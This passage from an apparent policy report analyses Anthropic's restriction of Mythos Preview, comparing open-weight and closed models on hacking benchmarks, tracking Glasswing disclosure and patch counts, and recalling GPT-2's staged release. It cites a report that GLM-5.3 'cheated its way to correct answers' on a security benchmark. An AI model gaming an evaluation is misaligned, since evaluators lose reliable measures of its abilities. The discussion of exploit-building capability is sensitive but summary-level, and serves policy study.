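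Epoch traced part of the disagreement to some testers' use of an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic had finished the model. This version was very close to GPT-5.5. The other cause was that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were nearly saturated, meaning scores were about as high as they could go. Harder tests released later showed a larger gap. On one of them, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to a social media post embedded in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The post attributes the scores to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

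Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure exploit development, writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a major advance in finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Anthropic's lead in finding flaws may therefore have already been small at the time of the announcement.

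Mythos Preview's lead in attacking networks was larger but didn't last long. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones by the summer. The best two solved it in six and seven of ten attempts, at least as often as Mythos Preview had in May. Some of the four may have been Anthropic's own. Testers also usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so customers would have found these models less useful for an attack.

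### AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models

For its July comparison, AISI tested the two open-weight models it considered most likely to lead in hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 called for at least ten years' experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates.

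GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger open-weight model. That seems the right model to use, since an attacker can download whichever is best. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

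AISI warned that its result applies only to hacking, so it can't show how long a withheld biology or voice capability would stay scarce. It also said the result could not predict whether future open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched came out before those jumps. Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026, but this is a guess based on a period of slower progress. AISI also did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the lag may have been slightly shorter than it measured.

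The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test and the model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks and involved ten security professionals. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's hacking index to GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026) and Epoch AI also compared models' general ability.

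| Who measured it | What they compared with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models on offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
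| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |

The estimates mostly agree with AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other organisations' data to put the lag in general ability at four to eight months. But CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, while AISI put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks, so the choice of test can change the estimate by several months.

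A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about six months behind overall. He thought the lag had shortened, but added that "the months are denser now". If the length of hacking task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long. That difference may reassure someone worried about how the best closed models compare with what criminals can download, but it doesn't give software maintainers any more time to fix flaws.

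### When open-weight models reached Mythos's level

Claims that an open-weight model had caught up began within three months of the Mythos announcement. On 1 July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, citing tests by the security company Semgrep and coverage in the Wall Street Journal. This is plausible, because Epoch was least sure that Mythos Preview had much of a lead in finding bugs. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking overall than the strongest closed American models.

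Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

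In one of its ten attempts, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview, the most restricted closed model, was the first to do this, and in early April no other model could. An open-weight model did it less than four months later. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found similar progress. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks Irregular uses. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete one of them.

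Kimi K3 may owe some of its ability to closed models. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the hacking results as some support for this. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, withholding a model could lengthen its lead, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. It's unclear how much time this would add.

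GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, which puts the release around the end of August, just under five months after the Mythos announcement.

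Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits "have now arrived". Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on the group's ExploitBench test, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

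Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had matched only part of what Mythos Preview could do. If Barry's 6 to 7 months are counted from the August release, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. It completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), so its average success rate was at most 23%. Epoch lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though Irregular may have changed the scenarios between the two tests. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular's best results for closed models were 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12.

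These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into a working exploit but worse at sustaining a long attack. AISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was further behind on ranges than on narrow tasks. In November the evaluation company Vals found this pattern in a DeepSeek model, according to Mediafax. The DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives across two simulated break-ins, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder break-in, which required moving from one organisation's network into another's, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

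Some tests show no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes one by the security firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in purpose-built web applications and beat five closed models. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test didn't include Mythos, and with scores this high, a better model couldn't score much higher.

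Another problem with testing models on finding flaws in open-source code is that they may have seen the code in training. Irregular reviewed successful GLM-5.3 runs and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of them. Irregular had noticed this in closed models too, so memorisation could either widen or narrow the measured gap.

The best estimate is that open-weight models took a little under five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, and longer at sustained attacks on networks. They may have matched it at finding flaws in three months or less.

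### Whether open-weight progress makes withholding moot

Uren argued on 26 June 2026 that open-weight progress had already ended the debate over restricting Mythos. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. He took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, an effort he called "an unwinnable battle". He thought governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into security, to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

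His main evidence was an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January. It was competitive on structured security tasks with Opus 4.5, released only about two months earlier, and GPT-5.2, released only about six weeks earlier. He also thought that by June, the hacker who used those two closed models to break into at least 14 companies could have automated the attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine.

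Uren seems right about this kind of routine hacking. Withholding Mythos could not have stopped an attacker who needed only what Opus 4.5 could do. But he also acknowledged that Kimi 2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and that nobody could simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. Anthropic had restricted Mythos largely because of its ability to exploit flaws. When Uren wrote, the best open-weight hacking model was GLM-5.2, and it took about two months more before anyone could download a model that built exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos therefore still had some effect on attackers' ability to exploit flaws in June, and it had some effect on sustained attacks for longer.

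The remedy Uren proposed also takes time. An organisation that has to replace old software or separate its networks is better off if the strongest attack tools arrive in September instead of April. His argument shows that withholding can't be the whole policy, but it doesn't rule out withholding to gain a few months.

The case for his view got stronger at the end of August. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw and combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Someone who can do that gains little from getting past Anthropic's restrictions, at least for attacks that need only one exploit.

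Meanwhile the best closed models had moved further ahead. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had strong protections and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, no planted route for an attacker. However, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result still suggests that Uren's argument has to be tested again for each new capability. Even if open-weight models match Mythos Preview, restricting a model that can take over a network like this one isn't pointless.

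The researcher Nathan Lambert has a different objection, that the lead time may not have been worth much. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, because more than a month after GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold, there was little public evidence of major change. On 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but said he was nervous about it.

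The calm in September is weak evidence about what attackers could have done with Mythos in April. By September, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other models to fix flaws, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced better-protected software than attackers with a leaked Mythos would have faced in April. Some attacks also take months to prepare or discover. But if the damage from GLM-5.3 stays small even on systems left unpatched since April, Lambert's view will look much stronger.

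## What defenders do with the extra time

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to act before attackers had a comparable model. The restriction could reduce harm after attackers had one only if defenders used that time to repair software, change procedures or disconnect exposed systems.

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommended making the most of "adaptation buffers" as a more realistic and less authoritarian policy than nonproliferation. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes such a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. A closed rival with effective safeguards doesn't necessarily end the buffer, but an open-weight release does. By that definition, the buffer for building exploits lasted a little under five months,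 from the Mythos announcement to the release of GLM-5.3.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They pointed out that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses as well as bad ones. In the break-even calculation, adaptation corresponds to d, the fraction of future harm that defenders prevent regardless of which provider an attacker uses. Project Glasswing was an attempt to raise d while Anthropic slowed the model's spread.

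### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Someone has to find a flaw, check that it is real and tell the software's maintainers, who then have to write a patch. An attacker can still use the flaw until users install the patch.

Finding flaws was the fast part of the work. According to Anthropic, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

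People had to verify the flaws that Mythos Preview reported. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had tried to reproduce 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but judged only 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious, so Mythos Preview had often overrated a flaw's severity.

Anthropic next checked whether a fix already existed and sent the maintainers a report. By 22 May it had disclosed 530 serious flaws this way, and another 827 confirmed ones were waiting to be disclosed. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, while others wanted all the findings at once, without Anthropic checking them first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement with a project on a sustainable pace before sending it many findings, and to including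 a draft patch when its tools produce one.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, which would make it too low, because the slowest repairs were still unfinished.

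The final step, installing the fix, is the hardest to measure, and Anthropic does not count installations. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a Linux kernel flaw that an Anthropic researcher had reported. Claude had written an exploit for it that took full control of some servers. Kernel developers released the fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing theirs. A researcher counted about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature exposed to the internet, and saw traffic that appeared to come from people looking for the flaw. Hackaday had not yet seen mass exploitation.

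### Disagreement over how many flaws were fixed

The most persistent outside count comes from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its posts. In September, its researcher Patrick Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had marked 202 as fixed in its ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time.

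The table also shows the May totals for flaws of every severity and the latest totals from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May totals to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
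| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concluded from the ledger that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months. The dashboard's patch count rose by 208 over roughly the same period. That count includes every patch that maintainers released after receiving a report, even if they never replied to it. Anthropic has not explained why so few of these patches are labeled "fixed" in the ledger. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic keeps most details of a finding secret until its disclosure window closes.

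The choice of denominator matters even more. The 217 fixes are less than 0.6% of the 37,966 possible flaws, while the 629 patches are 12% of the 5,087 reports. The second percentage better measures how maintainers responded, since they can't repair a flaw nobody has told them about. But it leaves out the unreported findings, many of which are probably real and remain in the software, where an attacker with a similar model could find them.

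Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as two of Anthropic's own findings that turned out to be the same bug. VulnCheck therefore misread the more than 1,600 duplicates when it treated them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Its September post gives better evidence for that worry, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already identified. If friendly researchers can do that, attackers can too, so a finding waiting in Anthropic's queue gets riskier as other models improve.

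VulnCheck's claims about quality were better supported. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, noted that Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings is based only on the roughly 17% of findings that outside firms had reviewed. That rate also counts real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

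KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, with 120 findings in 15 projects. It checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are KIberblick's own, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,087, but the results suggest that sending fewer, better reports can produce more fixes per report.

### Who managed to fix what

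Organisations that fixed their own code did much better than the open-source totals suggest. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 before releasing that version, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks earlier in the year. Mozilla controls Firefox's code and releases, so it didn't have to wait for another maintainer to respond to a bug report.

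Microsoft, another partner, had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft credits AI for the increase, but nobody outside the company can tell how much came from Mythos rather than other models. Anthropic's ledger excludes flaws that partners find and patch privately, so VulnCheck's count leaves out what may be the most valuable part of the programme.

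The results for curl, a heavily audited code library, were much less impressive. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from a Mythos scan in May. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's developers had already used several AI scanners, so this was an unusually hard test and a poor guide to what a scan would find in neglected code.

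A second batch of reports was no better. On 8 October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can request for their own projects, provided they check the results themselves. Stenberg received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that were published, VulnCheck lists 19 as not vulnerabilities, six as low severity and nine as awaiting a decision. The scanner relieves Anthropic's bottleneck in checking findings by moving that work to maintainers, who were already the bottleneck in patching.

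Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts because of the total volume of reports. Its maintainers no longer have a private period to prepare fixes for those flaws before attackers can read about them.

Epoch AI looked for an effect across a larger group by counting the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and organisations that search harder will find more flaws even with an older model. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

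In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) harshly criticized the May results. He called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and found it suspicious that almost nothing in the data had been patched. His complaint about patches came early, when few reports were 90 days old, and his claim about other models goes further than Epoch's evidence, which leaves the question open.

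Schneier also objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can confirm that it hasn't been changed. The hash can't show that the flaw is real. Anthropic has also been slow to release the descriptions. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines without an update.

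### Whether the lead was long enough

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, roughly the time it takes to patch one serious flaw. If GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead, open-source maintainers had time to fix almost none of the flaws except those Anthropic had reported at or before the announcement. There were some of these, because Anthropic had begun scanning some months earlier.

The longer lead over open-weight models allowed more repairs. Shortly after GLM-5.3 became available for download, the dashboard showed 421 patches. But between May and November, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. At 23 a week, they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still unpatched in November. Some of those reports are false alarms, and others describe flaws too minor to fix. Even if only a quarter need a patch, the work would take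 about a year, much longer than any estimate of the lead.

Large companies didn't finish in time either. Microsoft released about 3,500 fixes from September through November, more than two thirds of the year's total (the September and October counts are from Hackaday). Some of the searching and repair must have happened earlier, but customers could install these fixes only after GLM-5.3 was out.

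Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. A customer who takes a month to install updates may therefore be in more danger just after a fix comes out than before it. Each new patch creates this risk, so the many fixes released in autumn 2026 helped organisations that update quickly but may have temporarily hurt some of the others.

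Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched has also become less dependable. In November the research firm Calif published a Java flaw early because the details had leaked, a month after the same thing happened with its PHP flaw. The Java fixes came out that afternoon, according to Hackaday.

Some organisations have responded by shortening the steps. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. The OpenSSH team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. That saves time, but a faulty patch can do damage of its own. For example, a Microsoft update in April could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly.

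These changes may matter more than the number of patches, because a patch removes one flaw, while a faster release schedule shortens how long users are exposed to each later flaw, whichever model finds it. They are also harder to credit to Anthropic's restraint. Vendors were reacting to the number of flaws AI tools were finding, and a public release of Mythos would have given them at least as strong a reason to hurry, though attackers would have been better equipped.

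### Defenders outside the programme

A hospital or a small software company could not use Mythos Preview in April 2026, even with honest intentions. Critics of withholding can argue that this leaves most defenders unprepared. When a comparable model reaches attackers, the hospital will have had no chance to examine its systems with Mythos, and the company's software will still have flaws that Mythos could have found.

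Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software everyone else relies on, so fixing it protects organisations that never use the model. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation likewise presented the programme as help for the maintainers of the world's code. This argument is persuasive for products such as Windows and Firefox, because a hospital that keeps them updated benefits without running a scan or employing anyone who could interpret the results.

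This argument is less persuasive for the software attackers favour. Content management systems, which run many of the world's websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted in the first half of 2026. Many were in WordPress plugins, which are often written by small developers. Anthropic's open-source scan covered some website software, including Joomla and Ghost, but neither the scan nor the partners could fix an application a hospital had commissioned for itself.

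Defenders without access to the best model still had other tools. Anthropic opened its Claude Security scanner to business customers around the end of April, and within three weeks they had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Only 97 open-source patches were known by then. Anthropic attributes the gap to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So lack of access to the best model was not the main obstacle for organisations with staff to do the repairs.

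Outsiders probably lost more help with checking suspected vulnerabilities than with finding them. Epoch thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could test a suspected vulnerability by building a working exploit. A small team with little time for checking would benefit most from that. Unfortunately, the ability to build exploits is also what makes the model dangerous, so Anthropic could not easily offer the benefit without the risk.

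On 21 August Anthropic tried a compromise, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company let Claude Security customers have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and set aside $35 million for open-source security. Customers receive the model's findings but can't give it instructions directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains. This meets much of the objection and makes some of the earlier restriction look avoidable. The compromise came four and a half months after the announcement and only days before GLM-5.3 was available to anyone. Misuse is still a risk, because a list of flaws in widely used open-source code is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer.

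OpenAI has also aimed programmes at defenders. According to TechInformed, it launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced around 30 April 2026 that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders. Epoch says another programme, Daybreak, adds to the total investment in finding flaws. An organisation that Anthropic turned away might therefore have got help from OpenAI, though GPT-5.5-Cyber was restricted too.

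In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for bugs. The model identified 2,300 possible bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them. It also built 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at roughly $1,279 each. OpenAI said it was reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel bugs of the same type and publicly discussed about 300 more. One group of developers has to review all these bugs and patches, so a second company's programme for defenders doesn't double the number of repairs.

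### Whether attacks rose

If withholding Mythos prevented many attacks, attacks should have increased once comparable models were public. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show only a small rise. The number of flaws newly known to have been exploited rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

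Attackers did seem to get faster by another measure. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But these figures end in June, about ten weeks after GPT-5.5 came out and two months before GLM-5.3 did. They also don't separate the weeks before GPT-5.5's release from the weeks after it.

Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, reported a sharper rise for the second quarter. In its press release, the company describes the same result both as a jump "from 8% to 40%" and as an increase of up to 40%, which are very different claims. Before Mythos existed as a product, Rapid7 had already recorded a steep rise in the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that were exploited, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. A further increase in 2026 could simply continue that trend. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, concluded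 that in the first half of the year AI mostly helped attackers with methods they already used.

Garrity thinks the danger was overhyped. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic. In his July report, the figure for all AI-found flaws was 14 of 1,061, about the same rate as for flaws in general. These numbers are hard to interpret because successful defence would produce them too. If Anthropic finds a flaw first and the maintainers fix it before publication, attackers have less reason to exploit it. Flaws that attackers find with their own models would settle the question, but the count of flaws credited to Anthropic doesn't include them.

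The evidence from autumn is more worrying but mostly consists of single cases. Besides the automated attack on a new patch, Google reported that intruders had begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of live break-ins. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH within about a week of its becoming public, and one group installed a backdoor that appeared to have been written with AI. However, only around 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 published flaws were on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November, though that list is incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy servers in the first half of the year, and the government had listed 12 of them.

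It is also too early to expect such totals to show the effect of GLM-5.3. If the median delay is still 80 days, half of the eventually exploited flaws published at the beginning of September would not be known as exploited until after 20 November.

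## Whether other developers and lawmakers follow

Defenders would have had longer to prepare for models like Mythos Preview if other developers had also held theirs back, or if a law had required it. One developer's restraint could help bring about either. Rivals might copy its example or take its public warning seriously. Customers and journalists might press a less careful company to explain why it doesn't do the same. Lawmakers might make a voluntary practice compulsory. A developer can also make a pledge and invite rivals to match it.

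Similar behaviour doesn't prove influence, though. Two companies that finish equally dangerous models in the same spring may both restrict them because of their own test results, or because the same government asked them to. A company may also become more careful after an accident of its own. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish these explanations.

| Route | Evidence of influence | Evidence of another cause |
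|---|---|---|
| Example | The rival says whom it is copying, or copies an arbitrary detail | The rival had the practice already, or its own tests found the same danger |
| Public warning | Officials cite the warning and act before they see the capability used | They would have reacted the same way to an ordinary release |
| Reputational pressure | The rival changes course after unfavourable comparisons | The change follows an accident or an official request |
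| Template for law | The law repeats the terms of the practice and binds companies that had not adopted it | Lawmakers were reacting to a particular harm |
| Matched pledge | The rival refers to the pledge, then carries it out | A law, a contract or an accident already required the same step |

### GPT-2 and staged release in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It also wanted researchers to discuss how to publish work that others could misuse. It released the smallest of four versions (124 million parameters) that month, followed by larger ones in May (355 million), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion). It used the time between releases to study misuse with outside partners.

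By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and some had adopted its approach. Hugging Face released a conversational system based on GPT-2 but kept the large version private. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

The best evidence of influence comes from the start-up AI21 Labs. It released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and described this as "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". Worry about misuse alone wouldn't have led AI21 to choose that size. OpenAI compiled this and other examples and had an interest in showing that its experiment was working, but AI21's own words support OpenAI's account.

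An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, also replicated the model and announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model and made the weights available. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Several groups had held back, but this one release was enough to give the public a full-size model more than two months before OpenAI published its own, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

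OpenAI kept to its schedule although other developers had by then released larger models, because it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. The last stage of the release therefore seems to have added little danger. The groups that followed OpenAI had lost little by waiting, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what companies would do with a model worth billions.

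CSET concluded that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of 2019. But in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) reviewed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that limits on access to language models became more common after GPT-2's staged release, particularly for powerful models from large companies. Groups founded to promote openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, kept publishing their models.

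OpenAI tested a staged release with GPT-2, which ended with everyone able to download the model, but the practice that spread was selling access through an API, which lets companies keep the weights private permanently. This protects their revenue as well as the public. Solaiman acknowledged that powerful models may need more safeguards, but also noted that many of the companies now able to build them were large. GPT-2 may have made closed models easier to justify, but companies had a commercial reason to close them anyway.

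### Restricted image generators in 2022

OpenAI was cautious again with DALL-E 2, which creates images from written descriptions. In spring 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week, and later opened a paid beta to more than a million. Google Research was more cautious with its own image generator, Imagen, and released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse.

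The start-up Stability AI also limited access to its generator, Stable Diffusion, at first, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted release, according to Solaiman. On 22 August the company published the weights for anyone to download. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

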